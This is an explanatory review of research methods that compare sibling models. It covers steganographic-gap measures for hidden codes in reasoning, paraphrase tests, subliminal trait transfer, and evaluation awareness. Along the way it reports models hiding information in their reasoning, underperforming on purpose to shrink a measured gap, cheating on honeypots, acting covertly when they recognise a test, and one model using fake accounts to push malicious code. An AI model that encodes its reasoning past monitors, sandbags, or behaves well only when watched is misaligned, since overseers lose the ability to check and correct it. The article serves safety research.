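usable information = score with the text − score without it

A page in French contains plenty of information, but none of it is usable by a model that knows only English. In theory, the scores are the best that a model with given limits could achieve. In practice, Anwar and colleagues estimate them by prompting each model to answer immediately, without further reasoning. The steganographic gap is

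gap = receiver's usable information − sentinel's usable information

In this invented example, both models start at the same accuracy:

| | Without the text | With the text | Usable information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receiver | 40% | 90% | 50 points |
| Sentinel | 40% | 50% | 10 points |

The gap is 40 points. Dividing it by the receiver's usable information gives the normalised gap, 40/50 = 0.8, so the sentinel can't use four-fifths of what the receiver gets from the text.

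The normalised gap is easier to compare between tasks, but it can be misleading when the text hardly helps the receiver. If the receiver gains 2 points and the sentinel gains 1, the normalised gap is 0.5 although the models differ by only a point. It makes sense to report both the normalised gap and the difference in points.

### Tests with planted codes

To check the measure, Anwar and colleagues planted codes themselves. In one experiment, they used reinforcement learning to train three siblings to track a coin through a series of flips. The first was rewarded only for correct answers, which makes it a placebo clone. The second learned to reason with two codewords in place of "heads" and "tails", and the third learned four codewords, including those two.

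| Receiver | Sentinel | Normalised gap |
|---|---|---|
| Four codewords | No codewords | 0.92 |
| Four codewords | Two codewords | 0.29 |
| Four codewords | The same model | about 0 |
| Two codewords | No codewords | 0.70 |
| Two codewords | The same model | about 0 |
| No codewords | The same model | 0.01 |

When the four-codeword model read its own reasoning, its accuracy rose by 52 percentage points. The same text raised the two-codeword sibling's accuracy by 37 points and the placebo clone's by only about 4. The placebo clone had trained on the same task, so its gain was probably not small because it lacked skill at tracking coins.

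The number of unknown codewords didn't determine the gap. The two-codeword model lacked two of the four-codeword model's words, and the gap was 0.29. The placebo clone also lacked two words, both of the two-codeword model's, but the gap was 0.70. A sentinel that knows part of a code may be able to work out the rest. Researchers therefore have to measure how well a sentinel reads the text rather than infer it from how much of the code the sentinel has learned.

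The gap should disappear when any capable model can read the signal. Anwar and colleagues tested this with loan applications, using training data in which the correct decision was always to reject English applicants and accept Welsh ones. They trained Qwen2.5 7B to summarise each application without mentioning nationality and then decide from the summary. The training rewarded a negative tone for English applicants and a positive tone for Welsh ones. The model reached about 90 per cent accuracy, although the financial rule in the data was right only 70 per cent of the time.

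The tone of the summaries carried a code, but it wasn't secret, because the base model, which served as the sentinel, could use it as well as the trained model could. With the summaries, both models predicted the decision correctly 88 per cent of the time. The summaries raised the trained model's accuracy by 11 points and the base model's by about 22, which gives a normalised gap of −1. The base model gained more only because it had started lower.

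Longer training might have changed this. In an earlier, similar loan task used by Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues, the model also began with cues that anyone could read. After many more training steps, it switched to a private code that did produce a positive gap between the trained model and a base model.

### Choosing a sentinel

A sentinel that is weaker than the receiver can produce a negative gap. In another experiment, Qwen2.5 14B read its own reasoning on maths and other problems, while the sentinel read a copy with a varying share of the words in a simple cipher. When the sentinel was also Qwen2.5 14B, the normalised gap rose from 0 with no words in cipher to 1 with all of them. When it was the smaller Qwen2.5 3B, the gap was negative when few words were in cipher, because the smaller model was worse at solving the problems without the reasoning and so had more to gain from reading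 it.

A code can go undetected if the sentinel gains more from plain reasoning than the receiver does. Suppose plain reasoning raises a receiver from 70 to 95 per cent and a weak sentinel from 30 to 80. The gap, which is the receiver's gain minus the sentinel's, is 25 − 50 = −25 points. If a code then keeps the sentinel from rising above 60 per cent, the gap is 25 − 30 = −5 points, which still looks like no hidden content.

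A weak sentinel can also produce a false alarm, because it may fail to follow a difficult argument that contains no hidden code. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that either deliberate hiding or a difference in ability could produce the gap. They recommend using several sentinels of different strengths. If the gap persists with the most capable ones, a difference in ability is less likely to explain it.

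Even a capable sentinel may do badly on an unfamiliar style. In a second loan experiment, a sentinel trained on short, bulleted summaries was right only 48 per cent of the time on long, analytical ones. Its accuracy rose to 65 per cent when it was asked to rewrite each summary in its own style first. The receiver was right every time, so the apparent gap between the two fell from 52 points to 35.

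A close relative may have the opposite problem of being able to read some of the code. Anwar and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to write its reasoning in a cipher, then asked sentinels to recover a secret from it. The gaps were smaller for sentinels based on GPT-4.1 than for sentinels based on the newer GPT-5. Models from the same family may interpret text in similar ways, which could help one read another's code. But GPT-5 also has stricter safeguards, which may have affected its answers.

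The closest sibling is therefore not always the best sentinel. A seed variant that went through the same reinforcement learning might acquire the same code, and then the gap would be zero even if no person could read the text. A checkpoint from before that training can't have learned a code that arose later, but it may be worse at the task. The placebo clone in the coin experiment had neither problem. Making one for a real model is harder, because researchers would need to give it the same skills without letting it develop a code.

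The gap also depends on how long the sentinel reasons. When Anwar and colleagues had sentinels reason for longer about the coin texts, the gap shrank, and the sentinels more often worked out what the codewords meant. So a gap shows that a particular sentinel couldn't use the content with a particular amount of computation, but the content may still be readable.

### Choosing the question

The same text can have a large gap on one task and almost none on another. The simple cipher scrambled words but left numbers readable, and the numbers helped enough to keep the gap near zero when the task was to solve the original problems. The researchers had also inserted remarks about being in an evaluation into some of the texts. When the task was to detect those remarks, the gap rose sharply as more of the words were in cipher. Someone who checked only the answers to the original problems would have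 missed the remarks.

The loan summaries had a similar problem. They helped neither the trained model nor the base model identify the applicant's nationality, although the trained model had learned to vary its tone by nationality. A zero gap can therefore mean that both models can use the signal or that neither can, so the usable information for each model is worth reporting alongside the gap.

Anwar and colleagues suggest testing each text with a range of questions based on known dangers. This would still miss content that nobody thought to ask about, or that a model would use only after the test had ended. The receiver might also do badly on purpose to make the gap look smaller. It would have to match the sentinel's performance, because ignoring the text would make its behaviour look odd. Researchers can make this harder by keeping the choice of sentinel secret.

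### Training one clone on paraphrases

The steganographic gap compares two readers of the same text. Anthropic has used a different test, which Fabien Roger described in 2025, where two clones learn from different versions of the same reasoning:

1. Researchers collect reasoning from a model that has gone through reinforcement learning.
2. Another model paraphrases it, keeping the argument but changing the wording.
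3. The researchers fine-tune one clone of the base model on the originals and another on the paraphrases.
4. They compare how well the two clones solve new problems.

If the model's wording or formatting carried useful hidden information, paraphrasing should have removed much of it, and the clone trained on the paraphrases should do worse than the clone trained on the original text. Both clones start from the same weights and train on the same problems, so a difference between them should come from what the paraphrasing changed.

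Anthropic's May 2026 *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.8 describes a use of this test. Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4 paraphrase the model's reasoning on about 9,000 maths problems. The two clones performed very similarly on an internal maths test. Anthropic concluded that people can probably understand most of the information Opus 4.8 uses in its reasoning about maths.

The test took so many resources that Anthropic used reasoning from an earlier snapshot of Opus 4.8. It expects similar results from the final version, because the snapshot had already gone through most of its reinforcement learning and any encoded reasoning would probably have emerged gradually.

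Anwar and colleagues object that neither outcome of this test has a clear interpretation. If the clones do equally well, there may have been no code, or the code may have survived the paraphrasing. A code in the meaning of a text, such as which facts it mentions, survives any paraphrase that preserves the meaning. The clones may also have had too few examples to learn the code. Comparing the clone trained on the originals with the model that wrote them would help rule this out. If the clone solves nearly as many problems, any code it failed to learn can't have helped that model much.

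If the clone trained on paraphrases does worse than the clone trained on the original text, the paraphraser may have removed a hidden code. But it may also have left out an ordinary step of the argument, or written in a style that is harder for the base model to learn. Text from a closely related model may also pass on traits unrelated to the text's subject, which could make the clones differ too.

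To test the paraphrasing step, Anwar and colleagues taught a Qwen3 model six codes for an applicant's nationality. Two used the formatting of a loan summary, two its wording and two its meaning. The model made the right decision every time from the original summaries. After a paraphraser rewrote the summaries using instructions adapted from Roger's, accuracy fell to chance for one code but stayed between 84 and 100 per cent for the other five.

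A more aggressive paraphraser disrupted the codes in formatting and wording much more, but accuracy was still 95 and 100 per cent for the two codes in meaning. A language model judged that this paraphraser also lost or changed important content in 16 per cent of the summaries, compared with 3 per cent for the milder one. In one case, it changed an applicant's annual expenses to monthly expenses but kept the same figure. On summaries without any code, a sentinel's accuracy for applicants who should be rejected fell from 67 to 59 per cent. A clone trained on such paraphrases could therefore do worse even if the original summaries contained nothing hidden.

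These results show that paraphrasing can fail in either way, but not how often it does in Anthropic's test. Anwar and colleagues didn't train new clones on the paraphrases, so they didn't measure the effect on the final comparison. They also taught the codes explicitly, and codes that emerge from reinforcement learning may be easier to disrupt. Maths reasoning probably offers fewer ways to hide a signal in meaning than a loan summary does.

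The receiver outperformed a sentinel trained on 1,500 ordinary summaries without a code, by 27 to 52 points across all six codes. But the researchers knew what they had hidden and could choose a task that depended on it. An investigator of a real model wouldn't have that advantage. Anthropic's test doesn't require guessing what the hidden content is about, but it can detect only content that helps the model with the problems in the test. A code that helped with some other goal wouldn't change the clones' maths scores.

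Anthropic's June 2026 *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5 lists other checks on the model's reasoning but not the paraphrase test, although Anthropic found this reasoning somewhat denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models. The September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 doesn't list the test either. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models it had tested at controlling the content of its reasoning, and took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

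## What must two models share for a trait to pass between them through unrelated data?

When the data are lists of numbers, a trait passes far more strongly between two copies of one model than between different models. But two models don't have to share starting weights, training text or architecture for some of the trait to pass. This matters for sibling comparisons because a model trained on its sibling's output may acquire the trait it was supposed to lack.

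Researchers call this kind of transfer subliminal learning. Alex Cloud and colleagues first reported it in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the usual experiment:

1. Researchers give a model a preference, for example by instructing it to love cats. This model is the teacher.
2. The teacher continues lists of random numbers, such as "378, 232, 489".
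3. A filter removes every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. The student, a fresh copy of the same model without the instruction, trains on the remaining answers. The researchers then ask it questions such as "What is your favorite animal?"

Cloud and colleagues found that the student often names the teacher's favourite animal, although it has trained only on numbers. This happened in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and, for some animals, in Qwen2.5 7B. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the filter removed 23 to 38 per cent of the number sequences and that each student trained on 10,000 of the rest. Traits also passed through code and written reasoning. The signal works by changing the student's weights, unlike a hidden message that a model reads in context.

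In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, traits mostly failed to transfer when the teacher and student came from different base models, which suggests that the two must start from the same weights.

### Why shared starting weights help

*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) gives an intuitive explanation. A network has many accidental connections, so an instruction to love owls also slightly changes which numbers it writes. A copy of the network has the same connections, so training it to write those numbers also makes it favour owls. In a network with different connections, the same numbers may have nothing to do with owls.

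To test whether accidental connections cause the transfer, Hadley and Gultepe added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy version as both teacher and student. The student's change in preference became 1.9 times as large in a Gemma model and 1.3 times as large in a Llama model. If the numbers had carried meaningful associations, such as cats having nine lives, the noise should have weakened the effect. Hadley and Gultepe acknowledge that accidental connections may not be the only cause.

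Cloud and colleagues also gave a mathematical argument, which runs as follows in simplified form. Suppose fine-tuning gives the teacher its preference by changing its weights by a small amount Δ. For any input, this changes the teacher's outputs by about JΔ, where J is a table of how strongly each weight affects each output. A student with the teacher's original weights now takes one small training step to match those outputs. Its weights change by

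ηJᵀJΔ

where η is the learning rate. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η|JΔ|²

A square can't be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher's direction, and it moves the student in that direction whenever the teacher's outputs have changed. This holds for any input, including a list of numbers. If the student had started from different weights, its own table would replace Jᵀ, and the overlap could be positive or negative.

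This argument shows that a shared starting point is enough to move the student toward the teacher, but not that transfer is impossible without one. It also assumes that the student is trained on the teacher's full probabilities. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* points out that transfer is expected in that case, and that the puzzle is why it also happens when the student is trained only on the numbers the teacher wrote.

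The "start" in this argument is the base model just before fine-tuning. If two models begin pretraining with the same random weights but train on their data in different orders, they end pretraining with different weights, so the argument doesn't directly apply to them.

### Changing one shared feature at a time

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used seed variants to find out which shared features matter. Most of their models were versions of Pythia with 160 million weights. They taught each teacher to complete sentences such as "My favorite animal is the" with one particular animal, then had it continue lists of random numbers. They trained a student on 10,000 of the resulting sequences and measured the probability it gave to the animal's name as the completion of 50 new sentences of the same kind.

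Each student had a control, which was another copy of the student's base model trained with the same settings on numbers from the teacher's base model, which had no added preference. The student's gain is its probability for the animal minus the control's, so it excludes any effect of training on numbers in general.

Most combinations of training settings produced little or no transfer between different models, so an average could have hidden the successes. Tang and colleagues therefore counted exceedances, the runs in which a student's probability exceeded every control's for the same animal and pair of models. To see how many would occur by chance, they repeatedly shuffled which runs counted as controls. In 95 per cent of the shuffles, no more than 2 to 6 per cent of runs were exceedances, depending on the condition.

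The table gives the results for Pythia and for 1-billion-weight OLMo models. Gains are in percentage points and cover only the exceedances.

| What teacher and student share | Runs | Exceedances | Median gain | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pythia** | | | | |
| Same model | 6,000 | 97% | 35.3 | 98.9 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 12,120 | 47% | 6.0 | 85.7 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 6,000 | 16% | 1.9 | 29.2 |
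| Both different | 26,879 | 19% | 0.8 | 61.1 |
| **OLMo** | | | | |
| Same model | 1,050 | 86% | 9.6 | 50.2 |
| Same starting weights, different training text | 2,100 | 37% | 2.1 | 13.5 |
| Different starting weights, same training text | 1,050 | 48% | 3.4 | 14.1 |
| Both different | 2,100 | 37% | 2.5 | 12.2 |

Transfer occurred in every condition, so it requires neither the same starting weights nor the same data. It also occurred between Pythia models of different sizes (18 per cent of runs) and between Pythia and OLMo models (14 per cent).

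But the same model was by far the best receiver. Averaged over all runs with dogs as the favourite animal, its gain was 38 to 46 points larger than the gains in the other three Pythia conditions. Models that shared only their starting weights gained about 7 or 8 points more than models with different starting weights. Sharing only the data order made no detectable difference to the average gain.

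In the last two Pythia conditions, the median was 1.9 with the same data order and 0.8 with a different one, but this difference comes from the mix of animals. A preference for dogs passed on most strongly, and dogs made up about half of the exceedances with the same order but only a fifth with a different one. For dogs alone, the median was 3.3 points with the same order and 5.6 with a different one, so these results don't show that sharing a data order helps.

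In OLMo, shared starting weights made no detectable difference. The same-model condition gained 8 to 9 points more on average than the other three, which were too similar to rank. The OLMo runs used only elephants and fewer pairs of models, so a small effect could have gone undetected.

#### Siblings with the wrong label

Tang and colleagues planned to vary only the starting weights by using public Pythia runs labelled as having different starting weights and the same data order. They found that the weights differed at step 0 but were identical to those of the original Pythia by step 1. Because the runs didn't actually vary the starting weights, the researchers trained new models.

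Researchers retrained the original Pythia with the same seed, data order and software version, but on 8 processors instead of 32. Small numerical differences can build up during training. Transfer between the original and this copy was only about as strong as between models trained on data in different orders. Two models therefore count as the same here only if their finished weights match, and using the same training recipe isn't enough.

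#### Larger models

*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) found a similar gap between two larger chat models. A Qwen model told to love cats wrote a million number sequences. A Qwen student trained on them named cats in 57 to 80 per cent of its answers, depending on the settings, while a Llama student named them in a few per cent. Before training, the Llama model hadn't named cats in any of 1,000 answers. Each setting had only one run, though a smaller experiment with two seeds showed the same gap.

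An effect of a few per cent is easy to miss, which may be one reason earlier attempts to pass traits between different models seemed to fail. Tang and colleagues could detect small changes because they measured probabilities directly and trained thousands of student models. Their strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that also made the students worse at predicting ordinary text, so the effects may differ in size in models in normal use.

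### Placebo teachers

A student can also learn from a teacher's probabilities instead of its writing. In Tang and colleagues' version, the student continued passages of ordinary text, and the teacher calculated its probabilities for every possible next token. Training moved the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. Developers often use methods like this to train a small model from a larger one.

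The teachers in this experiment learned their preference from about 8,000 synthetic documents that mentioned in passing how much people love an animal, such as bears. Each control student learned from a placebo teacher, which was the same base model fine-tuned in the same way on documents of similar length and style that mentioned no animals. Some of these documents mentioned a lighthouse instead, without suggesting that anyone liked it. The placebo was useful because learning from any fine-tuned teacher made a student somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text.

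In all four Pythia conditions, every student preferred the teacher's animal more than its control did, and sharing the teacher's model gave students no consistent advantage. A preference for bears also passed between models of different sizes or families in 26 of 30 pairings. In 13 of them, the student picked up more of the preference from the other model than from a teacher built on its own base model.

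These results are less surprising than transfer through numbers because the teacher gave the student a probability for "bear" at every position, even though the text contained no animals. In a version that used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens, removing 43 animal names from the comparison greatly reduced transfer, and almost none remained when the teacher was Pythia-160M and the student was the larger Pythia-410M. Much of the preference probably passed through the animals' names, which have the same meaning in both models, rather than through accidental connections.

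### What the numbers carry

Tang and colleagues also tested whether number frequencies alone could pass on a preference. They counted how often each number came first in a teacher's sequences, then took sequences from a model without the preference and replaced every number with one drawn at random according to those frequencies. The new sequences kept none of the teacher's ordering and had no connection to the prompt.

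Students trained on these sequences kept 40 to 92 per cent of the original gain across four animals and three Pythia models, and 5 to 36 per cent for elephants in four OLMo models. The particular numbers mattered. The gain almost disappeared in five of six tests when the researchers assigned the same frequencies to different numbers.

The Pythia result is partly due to sequence length. The teachers often wrote only one number before stopping, while the artificial sequences usually had ten. For dogs in the original Pythia, students kept 62 per cent of the gain with the full artificial sequences and 29 per cent when each sequence had one number.

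Cloud and colleagues found that shuffling the numbers across a teacher's answers removed most of the effect in GPT-4.1 nano, even though it didn't change how often each number appeared overall. Counting the numbers might therefore reveal part of the signal in a small base model but miss most of it in a larger chat model.

### Does transfer depend on low-rank adapters?

Nief and colleagues argue that subliminal learning is an artefact of LoRA, because it depends on the adapter's rank. With Qwen2.5 7B, a preference for cats passed best at rank 8 and a preference for eagles at rank 64. The effect weakened at higher and lower ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights.

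The effect was also fragile. One student was trained with Qwen's default system prompt, which says that the model is Qwen. It mentioned wolves in 50.4 per cent of its answers when the same prompt was present. Without the prompt, the rate was 12.9 per cent, compared with 8.9 per cent before training.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia et al., 2026) also found transfer only with low-rank training, but treats this as part of the mechanism. In this account, an instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's activations in a particular direction, and the student learns to shift its own in nearly the same direction. Removing that direction from the teacher while it wrote the numbers prevented almost all of the transfer. The account also fits the weak transfer between different models, which represent concepts differently. OLMo's direction for a trait made OLMo worse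 at predicting numbers written by a Qwen model with that trait.

Blank and colleagues also concluded that transfer needs an adaptive optimiser, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight. Tang and colleagues produced transfer in Pythia without either condition, by training all the weights with plain gradient descent, which uses one learning rate for every weight. With adapters, the best learning rate for plain gradient descent was several hundred times the best rate for an adaptive optimiser, so a test at an unsuitable rate could easily miss the transfer.

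Low-rank adapters still made transfer easier. When Tang and colleagues trained all the weights with an adaptive optimiser on 10,000 sequences, they found no transfer at any of eight learning rates. They cite other work in which this kind of training did produce transfer, with far more data or a different kind of teacher, so adapters aren't necessary. But adapters may explain why the effect appears so readily in small experiments, including those that use fine-tuned clones.

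### When a control has trained on its sibling's output

A reference model trained on paraphrases of a text makes memorisation of that text look weaker than it is. Similarly, a control trained on its sibling's output can make the trait under test look weaker than it is, because the control may have acquired the trait too.

The same problem can hide a model's self-knowledge. If a sibling acquires the model's habits, the sibling's description of itself will fit the model better, which lowers the measured self-advantage.

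A model can also gain a skill from a sibling through data that don't seem to teach it. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), researchers trained a Qwen model to count letters in words and then had it answer ordinary instructions. A copy of the original model became better at counting letters after training on those answers. A control trained on answers from a model without the counting practice stayed at the original accuracy of 26.6 per cent.

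A sibling can still pick up a trait when every mention of it has been removed from the data and several models separate the sibling from the source. Vo and colleagues trained a Qwen model to prefer owls, trained a fresh copy of the original on number sequences from that model, and repeated the process for ten generations. The first model mentioned owls in every answer about animals, the next generation in 55.6 per cent and the tenth in 21.1 per cent. The original model mentioned them in none of its 300 answers. These figures come from three chains, and the researchers chose two of them because many of their number sequences passed the filter. Other chains could lose the trait faster.

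A contaminated sibling can also show no sign of the trait in a behavioural test. When Vo and colleagues removed Qwen's default system prompt, the tenth-generation models stopped mentioning owls, but their activations were still shifted towards those of the models that preferred owls. An evaluator may also test for the wrong trait. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) gave teachers preferences for particular colours, animals and cities. In 75.3 per cent of 900 cases, the student's probability rose more for some other answer than for the one the teacher preferred. For example, a teacher that preferred emerald could raise the student's probability for "green" more than for "emerald".

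Using a control from another model family reduces the risk of a trait passing between models when the generated data are numbers, but the risk may be greater with ordinary text. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* describes how positive sentiment about subjects such as New York City passed between model families through normal-looking text. Such text can contain real associations that any model could learn, so the transfer doesn't depend on a shared starting point.

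The safest control has never trained on output from the model under test. If both siblings must train on generated data, researchers can give them the same text from a third model, but this may not affect them equally. Tang and colleagues found that the ability to pass on a preference and the ability to acquire one develop separately during pretraining. Across pairs of checkpoints from one Pythia run, the gain was roughly

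gain ≈ teacher's strength × student's receptiveness

and this accounted for 85 to 97 per cent of the variation, depending on the run and the animal. Two checkpoint siblings that train on the same text can therefore acquire different amounts of its author's preference, and a later comparison could mistake that difference for an effect of the training that separates them.

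## Can siblings show that a model's behaviour depends on knowing it is being tested?

A sibling comparison can show that behaviour depends on knowing about the test if the two models differ in their awareness of tests and in little else. The pairs researchers have compared so far usually differ in other ways too, and some of the clearest results come instead from changing a single model's prompt or activations.

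Developers test models to learn how they will behave in ordinary use. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, can make the results misleading, because a model might behave well only when it notices the test. Evaluation awareness is one part of situational awareness, which also includes a model's knowledge that it is a model.

Discussions of evaluation awareness often conflate three claims: that a model can tell tests from real use, that it says so, and that it behaves differently because of it. Researchers can check the first by showing the model tests and real conversations and seeing whether it can tell which is which, and the second by reading its reasoning. Only the third calls for a sibling that differs in awareness alone, because researchers need to know how the same model would have behaved on the same test if it hadn't noticed it was being tested.

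The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) includes a result for a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2. According to a Chinese news article about the institute's results, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), in 96 per cent of runs the model considered whether it was being evaluated.

That rate doesn't show how the awareness affects behaviour. A model can consider whether it is being tested and decide it isn't, or raise the possibility just as often in real use. The high rate also makes an effect harder to measure, because only 4 runs in 100 are left for comparison, and those may involve unusual prompts.

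In an AISI test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better when Anthropic and AISI investigated. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two organisations disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. The newer models may differ from Mythos 5 in both respects, so comparing their behaviour can't settle the disagreement.

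### Recognising a test and mentioning it

A newer model can recognise evaluations more often than its predecessor but remark on them less. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites AISI's results for two successive Claude models. When AISI asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.5 identified evaluations 12.5 per cent of the time and Opus 4.6 did so 45.5 per cent of the time. The rate of spontaneous remarks about being evaluated fell from 11.0 to 2.3 per cent, so anyone counting only those remarks would have concluded that awareness had fallen.

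Asking a model whether it thought it was being tested may prompt it to consider the possibility for the first time. Remarks about tests can also become more common for unrelated reasons. According to web notes titled *Evaluation Awareness*, Claude Mythos Preview made about 30 per cent more of these remarks than Opus 4.6, and Anthropic attributed this mainly to more refusals and a new way of phrasing them.

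Anthropic has also looked for evaluation awareness in models' activations. For Mythos 5.2, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge model scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the audited model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that 43 per cent of transcripts scored that high, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1, but that Anthropic reported little about whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much. The score also rests on a judge's reading of single runs, with no matching run in which the model was unaware of being tested.

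A model's stated belief may not drive its behaviour. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues put Mythos 5 in simulated copies of the July test (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). It often reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

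A model may also misbehave even when it recognises a test. The overview *where we are on evaluation awareness* describes tests of Meta's Muse Spark by Apollo Research, a company that evaluates AI models. Muse Spark named Apollo in its reasoning and called scenarios "classic alignment honeypots", meaning traps that tempt a model to misbehave, but it still acted covertly and underperformed on purpose.

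### How well would a less aware sibling do?

Much of the current work started with a 2025 study by Joe Needham and colleagues, who found that leading models could tell transcripts of tests from those of real use much better than chance. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) reports that the models' judgements correlated strongly with people's. The clues included terms specific to tests, tools for submitting answers and unusually formal conversations.

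Recognising a stilted conversation takes no special knowledge of AI testing, so a high score at telling tests from real conversations may show mainly that the tests look artificial. A sibling trained without any text about AI evaluation can help to measure this. Suppose the original model labels 90 per cent of tests and 10 per cent of real conversations as tests, a difference of 80 points, while the sibling labels 85 and 10 per cent, a difference of 75. Training on text about AI evaluation then accounts for only 5 of the 80 points, and the rest comes from clues that any similar model could use.

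Later benchmarks have mostly used other baselines. *AwarenessBench* tests, among other things, whether models can tell if they are in training, under evaluation or in use, and compares their scores with guessing and with the scores of 36 people. Telling these situations apart was the only one of the 13 skills compared on which the median model outscored people. But people are a weak control, since they have read far less about AI benchmarks than a language model's training data contains. EvalAwareBench, which Changling Li and colleagues introduced in 2026, separates how recognisable a test is from a model's tendency to act on that recognition.

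Baek, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, tried to remove the obvious clues. They had GPT-5 write 100 pairs of paragraphs, with one paragraph in each pair written like an AI researcher and the other like an ordinary user, and attached them to programming questions. Models were 13 to 27 percentage points more likely to say they were in an evaluation when the prompt was in the researcher's style. Even when the system prompt said they were deployed, they said they were in an evaluation 15 to 55 per cent of the time.

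Baek and colleagues also compared siblings by giving 240 of these prompts to the "thinking" and "instruct" versions of three models, along with a statement that the model was helping a real user. The thinking versions, which reason at length before answering, suspected an evaluation more often, by 9.3 points for the largest Qwen3 model and 30.8 points for a smaller one.

All the prompts were artificial, so this doesn't establish that the thinking versions are better at recognising tests. They may just be more suspicious in general, and a version that suspected every prompt would get the highest score. Researchers would also need to show the same siblings real conversations and subtract their false alarms.

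### Awareness at different checkpoints

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, tracked two Olmo 3 models' recognition of tests, and their remarks about being tested, through training. To find how a model represents a test internally, they used 16 pairs of prompts from earlier work by Tim Hua and colleagues. The prompts in each pair differed only in wording such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". They averaged the differences in activations between paired prompts to get a direction, then checked whether it could separate real conversations from prompts in MASK, a test of honesty.

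The base models already separated the two to some extent. They had no training as assistants, so this part of the ability must come from pretraining or from simple differences between the texts. The 16 pairs were closely matched, but the conversations and the MASK prompts also differed in topic, style and length. Separation improved after supervised fine-tuning and then stayed about the same.

Heidari and colleagues had GPT-5.4 score the models' answers to 1,000 MASK prompts for signs that the models were aware of being tested. The table shows the percentage of answers with any sign and the percentage with a clear sign, meaning an explicit statement or an apparent change of strategy.

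| Checkpoint | 7B: any sign | 7B: clear sign | 32B: any sign | 32B: clear sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 3.7 | 0.2 | 3.4 | 0.1 |
| After DPO | 2.5 | 0.2 | 3.8 | 0.1 |
| Thinking version | 3.2 | 0.2 | 6.1 | 0.1 |

The increase came entirely from weak or ambiguous remarks, and clear signs were slightly rarer after post-training. The thinking version also differs from the base model in that it writes out its reasoning, which gives it more opportunity to comment on a prompt. Across individual prompts, the internal signal correlated only weakly with the remarks, never above 0.19 in absolute value, and for most models a random direction did about as well.

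Heidari and colleagues didn't score the honesty of the answers, so their checkpoints can't show whether awareness affected it. A comparison of OpenAI's o3 before and after training against scheming does include behaviour. According to Longterm Wiki, the training reduced the model's covert actions from 13 to 0.4 per cent, while its evaluation awareness rose from 2.3 to 4.5 per cent. If those figures captured all of the model's awareness, the 2.2-point rise could explain at most a small part of the 12.6-point drop in covert actions. But unspoken awareness could have risen much more, judging by the figures for Opus 4.5 and 4.6.

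Comparing successive releases raises the same difficulty. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 did better than Sonnet 4.6 on most alignment measures and was also much more likely to mention that it might be in an evaluation. Either the new training improved its behaviour directly, or it behaved better because it recognised more of the tests, or both.

### Telling each sibling about the test

One way to separate these explanations is to tell both siblings that they are in a test and compare how much each one changes:

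extra sensitivity = change in the model's behaviour − change in its sibling's behaviour

As in the difference-in-differences method for memorisation, a difference in how well the two models usually behave cancels out.

peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, provides the numbers for two Claude models. The task was a honeypot in which a model could cheat by taking a shortcut. In some runs, the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line reduced Fable 5.2's cheating from 34 to 7 per cent and Fable 5.1's from 57 to 53 per cent. The extra sensitivity is

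(34 − 7) − (57 − 53) = 23 points

This is much better evidence about behaviour than a count of remarks, but it still has several weaknesses. The added line may work as a hint to behave well, and a model that follows hints more closely would react more strongly even if it was no better at recognising tests. A line that asked for good behaviour without mentioning a test would help measure this effect. A placebo line of the same length, such as one about the computer's operating system, would show how much any extra line matters.

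peralice calls the results very tentative and chose this line because it had been the most revealing in earlier work, so other wordings might have smaller effects. On the other hand, Fable 5.2 may have suspected a test in many of the runs without the line, which would make the measured effect too small. It cheated very little on most of peralice's other honeypots, but it did exploit flaws in an ordinary programming benchmark that nobody had designed as a trap.

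Telling a model that it is being monitored can similarly change what evaluators see. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI found that its agents wrote much less reasoning when told they were being monitored.

### Clones taught to act differently in tests

Researchers can also build a clone whose behaviour is known to depend on recognising a test. Hua and colleagues trained one on documents. The clone added type hints (optional labels in Python code) during evaluations but not in deployment. It also treated any contact with a fictional evaluation company as a sign of a test.

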